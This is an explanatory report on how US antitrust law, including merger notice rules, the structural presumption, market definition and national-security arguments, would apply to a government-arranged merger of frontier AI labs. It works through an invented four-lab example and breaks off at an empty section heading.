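# Antitrust law and a US government-arranged merger of AI labs

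## What a government-arranged merger would involve

US antitrust law protects competition between businesses, partly by restricting mergers between rivals, and it covers companies that build artificial intelligence. Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have predicted that the US government will draw the country's leading AI developers into a national effort, or proposed that it should. Some versions would keep the companies as separate contractors, while others would combine them. Deals that combine close rivals face the most scrutiny under antitrust law.

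A government-arranged merger is a combination of rival companies that the federal government proposes, brokers or presses for. The government does not have to own any part of the companies or sign the merger contract. The government has ordered no such merger of AI companies, so much of what follows applies old statutes and cases to a deal that nobody has yet attempted.

### Three ways to combine

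Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models, whatever their corporate form. The simplest way to combine two of them is for one to buy the other's stock or its assets, such as its trained models, data centers, and customer contracts. A single management then sets prices and decides what to train and when to release it. The deal is hard to undo later because the engineers have by then read each other's code.

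In a joint venture, the labs continue to exist and set up a new entity together, each contributing money, chips or people in return for a share. The labs still compete to some extent if they go on training their own frontier models. If they instead hand all of that work to the venture and promise not to duplicate it, the result is close to a merger.

Rivals can also pool models, chips and staff by contract while remaining separate companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists modest versions: joint safety testing, disclosure of incidents, shared computing for safety work, jointly built models for evaluation, and an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. Felstead expects labs that cooperate in these ways to keep competing for customers. Pooling everything needed to train a frontier model would go much further,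 because the companies would be selling products built on the same model.

OpenAI has already promised something similar. Its charter, which Felstead quotes, commits it "to stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI does. This is admirable as a safety pledge, but it is also a public commitment by one rival to stop competing with another, so the details would matter under antitrust law.

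### The labs and their owners

The main American frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and their ownership varies widely. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta builds its models in-house, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's operating business, and Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent in that business when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Amazon and Google have invested in it. Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models.

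A government that wanted Google DeepMind in a national lab would have to separate it from Google's search and advertising business or bring the rest of Google in too. Existing financial ties between some of the rivals would also complicate a merger. Google, for example, is an investor in Anthropic and competes with it.

The government may itself become an owner of the labs. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Minority stakes would not combine the three companies, but they would give the government some influence over all of them.

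### Who has proposed a single project

The idea reached a wide audience through *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay in which Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast an all-out race with China and a national-security effort he calls "The Project". Dubach, who scored the essay's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, interprets the essay as predicting that the state will absorb the frontier labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. Dubach contrasts this with Aschenbrenner's statement in the same essay that he is "a big believer in the American private sector".

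In November 2024, a narrower proposal received official backing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation doesn't mention merging companies, though people often cite it as a call for one national lab. The commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies" and to have the defense secretary give AI-related items a "DX" rating, which puts government orders for them ahead of other customers' orders. A program of that kind could run entirely through rival contractors, as most weapons programs do.

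The fullest account of such a merger is a fictional forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads the field and a Chinese rival is close behind. By August 2027 the White House has a contingency plan to seize the data centers of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. It would do so under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president carries out a negotiated version of the plan. The government shuts down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. The heads of the rival American companies and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance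 structure.

This plan is part sale of assets and part absorption of staff. According to a footnote, it is politically and legally possible because the companies' leaders cooperate, filing no lawsuits and accepting token payments for their chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that neither ending is a recommendation.

Other works start from a government project and focus less on how the companies would become part of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has centralized AGI development under its direct control, and sets out seven features to make such a project safer. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a security argument, describing every frontier lab as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party and concluding that the stakes are too high to leave things as they are.

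The reasons for centralizing are speed against China, secrecy and safety. The speed argument is mainly about computing power. Chips split among six companies to train six models could train one much larger model if they were in one place. The safety argument is that labs racing each other will cut corners, the "race to the bottom" that Felstead describes. Only the speed argument clearly requires combining the labs. The government could impose security rules on separate companies, and Felstead wants to ease the race through cooperation between labs that stay independent.

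### The worry about concentrated power

One concern about a merger is that a single lab would put too much power in too few hands. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of technology executives and government officials runs the combined project, and the story turns out tolerably because the committee happens to behave well. *AI 2027* itself warns that a small group with total control over superhuman AI "could seize total power".

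Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares today's lab chiefs to the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In both cases one person makes a choice that could eventually harm millions. A merger would leave that choice to fewer people, with fewer rivals to check them, unless the deal also created real shared control.

By contrast, a plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 favors an international agreement under which multiple companies in multiple countries develop AI slowly. The plan lists concentrated AI power in countries and companies among the dangers.

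Whether the government should own the AI labs is a separate dispute from whether they should merge, though people often conflate the two. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control and considers the calls for it typical of those that follow every major technological revolution. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman wants the left to expropriate the AI companies, which he regards as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. Neither position settles whether there should be one lab or several, since a government could own three labs and run them as rivals, and private owners could merge three labs into one.

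### The statutes and who enforces them

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (section 1) and forbids a company to monopolize a market or try to (section 2). Pooling by contract falls mainly under section 1 because it is an agreement between competitors. Serious violations, such as price fixing, can be crimes.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, so a plaintiff can challenge a deal before anyone has paid a higher price. The section covers one lab's purchase of another. A joint venture can come under both the Clayton Act and the Sherman Act, since the parents acquire shares in a new company and also make an agreement with each other.

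Four kinds of enforcer can go to court:

- The **Justice Department**, through its Antitrust Division, sues in federal court to block mergers or undo them. It alone can bring federal criminal charges under the Sherman Act.
- The **Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) shares the policing of mergers with the Justice Department, and the two agencies normally settle between themselves which of them will investigate a deal. The FTC can try a case before its own administrative judge and ask a federal court to hold up the merger in the meantime.
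- **State attorneys general** can use the same federal statutes, and most states have antitrust laws of their own. A state can ask a court to stop a merger that Washington likes, and can seek damages on behalf of its residents.
- **Private plaintiffs** are customers, rivals or others whom a violation has injured. They can ask for an order against the deal and, if they have lost money, for treble (threefold) damages. A rival has to show more than that a stronger competitor has made life harder: the injury must come from the loss of competition.

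The length of this list shows a gap in the legal footnote to *AI 2027*. The absorbed companies' silence removes one group of likely plaintiffs, but a state attorney general could still sue, and so could a software firm that used to make five suppliers compete for its business and now has only one.

### Immunity, defense and non-enforcement

A government that wanted the merger to survive such suits could offer the companies three kinds of protection.

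Suppose the only two ferry companies on a river merge at the government's request, and the fare doubles. If the companies have **immunity**, the antitrust laws don't apply to the merger, so a judge would dismiss an antitrust suit by a commuter or the Justice Department despite the higher fare.

If the companies have only an **antitrust defense**, the commuter's case goes ahead. They must raise the defense and prove that they met its conditions, for instance that an official approved the plan and that they kept to its terms. If they added a second route that the plan did not mention, the defense may fail for that route, and they may owe the commuter damages.

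**Non-enforcement** gives the ferry companies the least protection. The federal agencies have chosen not to sue, but the law has not changed and the commuter can still sue. The companies would then have to defend the merger on its merits, as if the federal government had never been involved.

All three can permit a merger, but none can force an unwilling company to take part. Even if a company has full immunity, ordinary corporate law generally requires its board, and often its shareholders, to approve a sale. To override a refusal, the government would need a different power, such as a statute that orders the transfer or a taking of property with just compensation. The commission's proposed DX rating would also fall well short, because it can oblige a supplier to fill a government order first but not to sell itself.

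### An example to test the routes

The rest of the analysis uses an invented example. Four labs sell access to frontier models in a single market. Lab A has 35 percent of sales, Lab B has 30, Lab C has 25 and Lab D has 10. A federal department, citing national security, asks A, B and C, but not D, to combine.

| Variant | What the labs do | Who is left to compete |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full merger | A, B and C all agree to become one company | The combined lab, with 90 percent, and Lab D |
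| 2. Joint project | A, B and C stay separate but train frontier models together | Four sellers, three of them relying on the same models |
| 3. A refusal | A and B agree to merge; C declines | A and B together, with 65 percent, and Labs C and D |

In the first variant, all the labs consent, so the only obstacle is the law. The second is harder to classify because the answer depends on how much the three labs continue to do separately. In the third, antitrust immunity could permit A and B to merge, but the government would have to compel C to join. C might well sue, as a rival facing a company more than twice its size.

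So far, the labs themselves have asked for permission to cooperate. Felstead cites Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance from regulators on which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. In 2026, labs sought an antitrust waiver. Granting either request would not settle what happens when a federal department asks for all of variant 1.

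## How merger law would judge the deal

A federal request to combine would not by itself change how merger law applies to Labs A, B and C. Without one of the protections above, their deal would go through the ordinary steps of notice to the government, a waiting period and an investigation. If anyone sued, there would also be a trial under section 7 of the Clayton Act.

### Notice, waiting and investigation

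The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Justice Department and the FTC before they close a large deal. According to Chambers' practitioner guide *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the requirement can apply in 2026 only to deals worth more than $133.9 million, and above $535.5 million it applies regardless of the companies' size. Any purchase of a frontier lab would far exceed both figures. The Act exempts transfers to a federal agency, but here the labs would be selling to each other.

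A longer version of the filing form took effect in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, finding that its benefits did not justify the burden on companies. On March 19, 2026, an appeals court refused to keep the longer form in place while the FTC appealed. The FTC returned to the earlier form but still accepts the longer one. Even the shorter form requires companies to submit documents that their officers and directors used to judge the deal's effect on competition. In the example, those might include a board presentation on what the combined lab could charge once its two closest rivals were gone.

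Other officials would see the filing too. Some filers must send a copy to the Department of War. California, Colorado and Washington have passed laws that require companies with headquarters or enough revenue in the state to file there as well.

Once the parties file, a waiting period begins, normally lasting 30 days. The agencies can end it early, which would be an easy way to help a deal that the White House wants. Until it ends, the labs have to run as separate companies. If Lab A began directing Lab B's researchers in the second week, it could owe penalties of up to $54,540 a day. That is about $20 million a year, a small sum for a frontier lab, but a court could also impose other orders.

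An agency with doubts about a merger issues a second request, a demand for documents and data. Chambers says a typical response runs to millions of pages and may take several months to assemble. The waiting period pauses until the companies comply, and then they usually wait another 30 days. In July 2026 the Justice Department announced a narrower, "targeted" second request. Attorneys at the law firm Paul Weiss, in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, see it as a sign of a commercially friendly stance. A targeted request would suit a merger of companies that compete in only one or two areas better than this one, since A, B and C compete in their main business.

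If the waiting period runs out and nobody sues, the companies may close the deal, but the agencies haven't approved it. They can still investigate and sue after closing, and no statute of limitations prevents them from doing so.

### Going to court

To block the merger, an agency has to persuade a judge. In February 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency would bring its merger cases only in federal court and no longer before its own administrative judge (Kowarski, 2026, *US FTC chairman commits to bringing deal challenges only in federal courts*). Fortes (2026), in *Slaughter ruling, Ferguson move narrow US FTC, DOJ merger differences*, argues that the practical differences between the FTC and the DOJ are disappearing, so it now matters less which of them would take the labs' case.

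Even a fairly quick merger case might take too long for a government in a hurry to combine three AI labs. In December 2025 the FTC sued to stop Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesives, from buying its rival Liquid Nails for $725 million. It won a permanent injunction on August 14, 2026, after a seven-day trial (FTC, 2026). The case took eight months from complaint to judgment, which is fairly quick, and it concerned an ordinary hardware-store product. Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel's Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026) advises merging companies to prepare for a full trial of this kind.

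### The section 7 test and the presumption

Section 7 bars a deal that "may" substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. According to Chambers, the government must show a reasonable probability of harm, which is more than a possibility but less than a certainty. Harm includes higher prices, worse quality and slower innovation. The last two may matter more here because frontier labs compete largely by releasing better models.

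Courts start from market shares because a merger's effects on competition are hard to predict from scratch. *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) concerned a merger of two large Philadelphia banks that would have held at least 30 percent of the area's commercial banking. The Supreme Court held that a merger that produces a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially that it must be enjoined" unless evidence shows otherwise.

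Lawyers call this the structural presumption. A plaintiff who proves what the relevant market is and what shares the companies hold has made an initial case. The companies must then produce evidence that those shares are a misleading measure of competition. If they do, the plaintiff has to prove harm in more detail. The plaintiff carries the burden of persuading the judge throughout.

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) turn the presumption into numbers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal in either of two cases:

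- It raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.
- It raises the HHI by more than 100 points and creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market.

The guidelines date from the Biden administration, but the Trump administration kept them. Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that Ferguson rejected calls to replace them, citing the need for stability, and that the acting head of the Antitrust Division agreed. The FTC's complaint against Henkel relied on them.

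The agencies' merger guidelines do not bind judges, and their thresholds are contested. The 2010 guidelines presumed harm only when a merger raised the HHI by more than 200 and left it above 2,500. The Congressional Research Service (2024) said it was unclear whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies now do. The merger blocked in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) would have raised the HHI by roughly 600, so the case is weak authority for presuming harm from a rise of 100. In August 2026 the Federalist Society advertised an event on the future of the presumption (*Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank*, 2026).

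### Working the example

Before the merger, the four labs' shares give an HHI of 35² + 30² + 25² + 10², or 1,225 + 900 + 625 + 100 = 2,850. After A, B and C combine, one firm has 90 percent of the market and the other has 10 percent, so the HHI rises by 5,350 to 8,100 + 100 = 8,200.

The merging firms' shares are enough to check this increase. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². When three firms merge, it rises by 2(*ab* + *bc* + *ac*), which here is 2 × (1,050 + 750 + 875) = 5,350.

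In variant 3, where Lab C refuses, a merger of A and B alone would raise the index by 2 × 35 × 30 = 2,100, to 4,950. Even a merger of the two smallest labs, C and D, would raise it by 500 and create a firm with 35 percent of the market. The market is already so concentrated that a merger between any two of the four labs would be presumptively illegal.

Disagreements about where to set the threshold therefore hardly matter for the full merger. It would increase market concentration by more than 25 times the 2010 threshold and almost nine times the rise in the 1963 case. The labs' best chance is to show that the calculation uses the wrong market.

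### Which market?

A relevant market consists of the products that customers treat as close substitutes and the area where they can buy them. Economists often test a proposed market by imagining that one company controlled all of it. If that company could profitably raise prices by a small but significant amount, usually 5 percent, the market is broad enough. If too many customers would switch to something outside the proposed market, the market must be widened to include it. Courts also consider practical signs listed in *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962), such as whether the industry regards the product as a separate category and whether the product has its own prices and customers.

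The labs sell in several markets. The table extends the example to these markets, using invented market shares. In it, Lab B belongs to a large technology company with a cloud business, as Google DeepMind does.

| Possible market | Shares of A, B and C (percent) | Everyone else (percent) | HHI before | HHI after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models from the four labs | 35, 30, 25 | D with 10 | 2,850 | 8,200 | 5,350 |
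| The same, plus open-weight and Chinese models | 21, 18, 15 | D with 6, eight suppliers with 5 each | 1,226 | 3,152 | 1,926 |
| AI coding tools | 50, 10, 5 | Seven firms with 5 each | 2,800 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| Cloud services | 0, 20, 0 | Two firms with 30 each, four with 5 each | 2,300 | 2,300 | 0 |
| Hiring of frontier researchers | 30, 30, 20 | Four employers with 5 each | 2,300 | 6,500 | 4,200 |

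Section 7 applies to harm in "any line of commerce", so a plaintiff needs to win in only one of these markets. Harm to buyers of frontier models would still count even if the labs did not compete with each other in a large cloud market.

The cloud row also shows a limit of the HHI. Merging two labs that sell no cloud services adds nothing to the index, but the merger could still do harm if Lab D rents its chips from Lab B's parent. The parent would then have a reason to charge D more or give it worse service, and it might learn about D's training plans from D's orders. Coding tools raise a similar problem, because independent toolmakers buy models from labs that compete with them.

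The row on hiring concerns the labs as buyers of labor. The 2023 guidelines cover labor markets, which remain a priority under the Trump administration, according to Chambers. A researcher who can now bargain with three competing employers would have one offer from the combined lab. But if she could easily earn as much at a bank or a robotics company, the market would include those employers and the labs' market shares would be smaller.

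The main dispute is likely to be over how much open-weight and Chinese models compete with the combined lab. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a company that dislikes the combined lab's prices could switch without asking another lab for access. The labs would want to show that customers do switch, perhaps with records of accounts they lost to open-weight models or kept by cutting prices. A developer that gives its model away earns little from it, so revenue would understate these rivals' importance, and the labs would ask the court to count usage instead.

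A plaintiff would reply that cheaper models are poor substitutes when the work is difficult, and that security rules bar some customers from using Chinese models at all. Those customers might form a separate market. A defense contractor limited to American frontier models, for example, would gain nothing from a good Chinese one, and the combined lab could charge it more without raising prices for everyone else. If a government official justifies the merger by saying that Chinese labs have nearly caught up, that makes it easier to count their models as competition, but a lab can be a serious military worry and still be no use to an American hospital choosing a supplier.

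Defining the market more widely helps the labs only if it adds many rivals. If the four labs account for half of the wider market, the merger would raise the HHI by a quarter of 5,350, or about 1,340, which is still far over the threshold. The combined lab's share would fall to 30 percent only if the four labs together made up a third of the wider market. Even then, the remaining suppliers would have to be fairly small to keep the HHI at or below 1,800.

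Courts have differed on how broadly to define a market. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta held a social media monopoly, after finding that TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta's apps. The FTC has appealed. In the Henkel case, the FTC chose a narrow market, retail sales of construction adhesives. *FTC Alleges Consumers Stuck on Loctite and Liquid Nails Brands* (Sakkopoulos and Hale, 2026) infers that the merger would not have triggered the presumption of illegality if the market had included all construction adhesive sales. The FTC still won. A careful plaintiff challenging a merger of the labs would likewise look for a group of customers with few alternatives.

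### Efficiencies, entry and failing firms

If the court accepts the four-lab market, the companies could still try to rebut the presumption. Merging companies usually make one of three arguments.

**Efficiencies** are savings or improvements that a merger makes possible. To count in the merger's favor, they must be likely, verifiable and large enough to offset the harm to customers. The companies must have no other way to achieve them, and the efficiencies can't come from an anticompetitive cut in output. According to Chambers, courts have not routinely accepted the argument that efficiencies justify a merger.

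The labs' strongest claim would be that by pooling their chips they could train a much better model than any of them could alone. This is a real benefit, and engineers could estimate it. But the labs might get most of it by renting computing power or by training one model jointly, as in variant 2, so a judge could doubt that a full merger was necessary. The claim that the labs would save money by running one training program instead of three is weaker. Customers now benefit from having three programs because each lab has to keep improving or lose business, and the savings would come from ending that competition.

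**Entry** is the argument that new competitors would soon undo any harm from the merger. New rivals must be likely to arrive, do so in time, and be strong enough to replace the competition that the merger removed. The labs could cite xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which was competing with the leading labs within about two years. They could also cite Amazon and Microsoft, which already have cloud businesses and train their own models.

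But the merger itself would make entry harder. An entrant would face a company with most of the customers and three labs' worth of chips and researchers. Funding would also be a problem. Vaithyanathan (2026) points out in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that newcomers' most credible sources of money are often already the incumbents' commercial partners. Even one successful entrant might not restore the lost competition, since the deal would turn three independent labs into one.

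**The failing-firm defense** can permit a merger with a company that would otherwise leave the market. The company must be close to failure, have no realistic prospect of reorganizing in bankruptcy, and have tried in good faith to find a buyer who would do less damage to competition. Heavy losses are not enough if investors are still willing to fund them. Labs A and B, with the two largest shares of the market, would have great difficulty meeting this test.

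Lab C might qualify for the failing-firm defense if its investors withdrew. But the defense requires a search for a less harmful buyer, which would weigh against the government's plan. Selling C to Lab D would raise the HHI by 500, compared with 1,750 for a sale to Lab A, and selling it to an outside buyer with no frontier model would not raise the HHI at all. The defense could perhaps save Lab C's models and staff, but it would not justify a merger between A and B.

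A looser argument is that today's market shares are a poor guide to the future. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), where a coal company had committed most of its reserves to existing contracts and had little left to compete with. AI companies' shares can also change quickly when a new model comes out. That is a fair reason for caution about small differences in share, but it is less persuasive when a merger gives one company control of three of the four most likely sources of the next breakthrough.

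### If the labs form a joint venture

Variant 2 keeps A, B and C as separate sellers but has them train frontier models together. The HHI measured by sales stays at 2,850 because four companies still compete for customers. That figure is misleading if three of them sell the same model under different names.

The form of the venture determines whether the labs must give premerger notice. Under the rules Chambers sets out, forming a corporation counts as acquiring its stock, and the labs must report the acquisition if it is large enough. They must report forming a partnership or limited liability company only if one parent will control it, generally through a right to at least half of its profits or of its assets on dissolution. Three labs with equal shares of a limited liability company might therefore pool their most important work without a filing or a waiting period, though the agencies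 could still sue.

A court would then weigh the venture's benefits against its effect on competition. This inquiry is more open than the one for a full merger and depends more on the details of the contract. The labs would have a stronger case if each kept the right to train its own frontier models, set its own prices and leave after a few years, and if rules stopped the venture's staff from passing on customer information. Their case would be much weaker if they promised not to train models outside the venture.

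If A, B and C remain separate companies, they also risk liability for price fixing, which a merged firm would not face when setting its own prices. If their executives use the venture's meetings to agree on what each company will charge, they break the law even when the venture itself is lawful.

The labs would have little official guidance on what antitrust law allows. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, at the end of the Biden administration. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the work was still under way in July.

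### How AI deals have fared

American enforcers have so far been lenient toward AI deals. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder 2026) counts 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026, many of them for AI companies. The agencies did not bring a section 7 suit against any of them. The deals included Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, and Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus for at least $2 billion, which China's government blocked.

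Many of the best-known deals were not structured as purchases. *No Exit*, by Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, uses the term "reverse acquihire" for a deal in which a large company hires a startup's founders and key staff, then pays what remains of the startup for a license to its technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, in March 2024 for about $650 million. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google paid $2.7 billion in one with Character.AI.

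Regulators have disagreed about whether these deals count as mergers. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal was a merger because nearly all the staff had moved and Microsoft had licensed the technology, but then cleared it. Brazil ordered a merger review of the same deal. According to Snyder, US agencies looked into the question but did not reach the British conclusion. Broughman and colleagues want the US agencies to be tougher, and cite an existing filing rule under which the substance of a deal, rather than its form, determines whether companies must give notice.

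A government might be tempted to combine frontier labs by having Lab A hire Lab B's researchers and license its models. The negotiated ending of *AI 2027* partly resembles this, since the rival companies' staff join OpenBrain. But that plan also includes a sale of data centers, which section 7 clearly covers as an acquisition of assets. The Sherman Act would cover an agreement between two leading labs that one will stop competing, even if no stock or assets changed hands.

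Regulators have also let large partial stakes stand. Britain's regulator found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but not control, so it left their partnership alone. Vaithyanathan counts eight AI deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, and they placed nearly all of them outside merger law. Vaithyanathan objects that a test built around control misses power that builds up through minority stakes and computing contracts.

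American law is broader on this point, at least on paper. Section 7 covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock if the purchase may harm competition, with an exception for passive investment. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to DuPont's 23 percent stake in General Motors, about forty years after DuPont had bought the shares. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI is larger. The size of a stake doesn't prove harm, but the lack of a suit so far doesn't rule one out later.

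SpaceX's acquisition of xAI was a full purchase of a frontier lab, but it is a poor precedent for a merger of rivals. SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, had no frontier model of its own, so the number of competing labs stayed the same and the rise in the HHI for frontier models was zero by the 2*ab* formula. A purchase of xAI by OpenAI would have combined two rivals and raised the HHI.

The same is true of most of the deals in Snyder's count. Snyder argues that the agencies did not sue because they would have needed newer theories, such as that a startup might one day have become a rival, and they cannot find good enough evidence for these theories when a company announces a deal. This is plausible, though Snyder tests how well they would have fitted on only ten of the deals. The difficulty of finding evidence would not help A, B and C, because they already compete for the same customers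 and a plaintiff could prove it with their sales records and emails.

The agencies have challenged mergers between technology companies with clear overlaps. Snyder identifies two section 7 cases against other technology companies in the same period. The first concerned Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, a direct rival in wireless networks for businesses. The second concerned Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, which competed with it in certain kinds of engineering software. Both deals closed in July 2025, after the companies agreed to sell overlapping businesses.

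The labs could offer a settlement of this kind, and Chambers reports that the current leadership is more willing than its predecessors to accept one. The agencies generally prefer the sale of a complete, working business to promises about future behavior. But in the example, the overlapping business is the frontier lab itself. If the companies sold Lab C to an independent buyer, A and B would still hold 65 percent of the market, and their merger would raise the HHI by 2,100 points.

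## National security as an argument for a merger

The ordinary defenses would do little for Labs A, B and C, so their lawyers would probably turn to the government's own reason for wanting the merger. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. The combined lab would make the country safer than three separate labs would.
2. That gain in safety outweighs the harm from lost competition.
3. A court hearing an antitrust case may weigh safety against competition.

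The national security argument is that a court should allow the merger if it would make the country safer. Engineers and military experts could disagree for years about whether it would. But antitrust law mostly does not let judges weigh security benefits against harm to competition.

### Whether a judge may weigh security

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a professional society's code of ethics that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense, holding that even if competition sometimes does harm, the policy of the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". A defendant may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that the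 public would be better off with less of it.

That case was about an agreement between competitors, so it applies most directly to a joint project like variant 2. *Philadelphia National Bank* set a similar rule for mergers. The Court refused to allow an anticompetitive merger on the basis of "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits", because Congress had already made that choice.

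The clearest test of national security as an argument for a merger came in *FTC v. Alliant Techsystems Inc.* (1992), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Alliant and Olin were the US Army's only two suppliers of 120-millimeter tank ammunition. The Army had decided that its shrinking budget could support only one supplier, and it planned to choose one through a winner-take-all competition for a five-year contract. The companies agreed to merge before the competition could take place. The merged firm would have had the whole market, and the court estimated that the Army would pay between $25 million and $115 million more without the competition.

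Each company made one type of advanced combat round, so the winner of a contest would have to learn to make the loser's. The companies' security argument was that tank crews might run short of rounds if war broke out in the meantime. The colonel who managed the program testified that there was "some risk" of this, but added that he was not saying lives would be lost.

Judge Louis Oberdorfer blocked the merger. He quickly dismissed the claim that it would save money, citing both Supreme Court cases. But he took the security claim more seriously, writing that "circumstances could arise under which national defense priorities would override" the public interest in competition. He found no such circumstances here. The Army officially had "no objection" to the merger, and neither the Army nor the Justice Department had come to court to ask for it. The Army also had other ways to protect its supply.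 It could order the winner to use the loser's factory, or keep buying the advanced rounds from both companies for an extra $3 million to $4 million a year. In an emergency it could buy from a German manufacturer, as it had during the 1991 Gulf War.

The judge could leave room for a national security argument because the FTC was asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds up a merger until someone decides whether it is legal. To get one, the FTC had to show that it was likely to win and that the order would serve the public interest. National security can count as part of the public interest, even though it isn't a defense under section 7.

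A national security argument carries less weight at a full trial. The judge has to decide whether the merger may substantially lessen competition, and a threat from China doesn't change the answer. Judges have some discretion over the remedy, so a company could raise the threat at that stage, but only after the judge has found the merger illegal.

### The advice to go to the agencies

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, found only four defense mergers that the government had challenged in court, and judges had blocked all four (*Antitrust Aspects of Defense Industry Consolidation*, 1994). No court had allowed an otherwise illegal defense merger on the ground that security outweighed the harm to competition. At least 300 defense mergers had gone through without a challenge over about 15 years.

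The board therefore advised the Pentagon to take security arguments to the Justice Department and the FTC. Officials there can decide not to sue, and they are allowed to consider factors that a judge is not. The board expected them to give the Pentagon's views great weight if the Pentagon supplied facts and figures. The board, whose chairman, Robert Pitofsky, was running the FTC a year later, also opposed any exemption for defense mergers and wanted the Pentagon to write in the ordinary language of merger analysis.

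The board viewed most security claims as claims about efficiency, namely that the merged company would make a better weapon or make it for less. It reserved the phrase "national security considerations" for cases in which the country can't do without a particular factory or design team, and it expected such cases to be rare.

One of the four lawsuits shows how a government can sometimes have competition first and a merger later. In 1989 a court stopped Imo Industries from buying its main rival in tubes for night-vision devices, even though the judge accepted that the deal might help national defense. The two companies then bid against each other for the last big Pentagon order of that generation of tubes, which saved the Pentagon an estimated $23 million. After the contract was awarded, the FTC let them merge. This worked because competition for the older tubes was already about to end.

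The record consists of only four losses, and the Pentagon did not officially ask the court to allow the merger in any of them. The board's finding shows that companies cannot win by invoking security on the government's behalf. It is weaker evidence of what a judge would do if the defense secretary asked for the merger in person.

More recent cases haven't settled this. McLaughlin (2024), in *National Security and Competition*, concludes that judges consider the government customer's official view, its other ways of dealing with the risk, and what Congress has said. McLaughlin also argues that security and antitrust rarely conflict, because a merger that harms competition usually harms the military too, through higher prices or worse weapons. McLaughlin therefore advises companies to turn their security arguments into arguments about competition.

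McLaughlin's most recent example is from 2022, when the Justice Department tried to stop the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton from buying EverWatch, the only other bidder for a National Security Agency contract. In its complaint, the government called the work vital to the nation's security. The judge refused to grant an injunction because the evidence of lost competition was weak, and did not discuss security in the opinion. McLaughlin sees this as a sign that there was no conflict between security and competition to resolve. That is plausible, but the fact that the judge did not mention security is only weak evidence for it.

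### What the Pentagon has wanted

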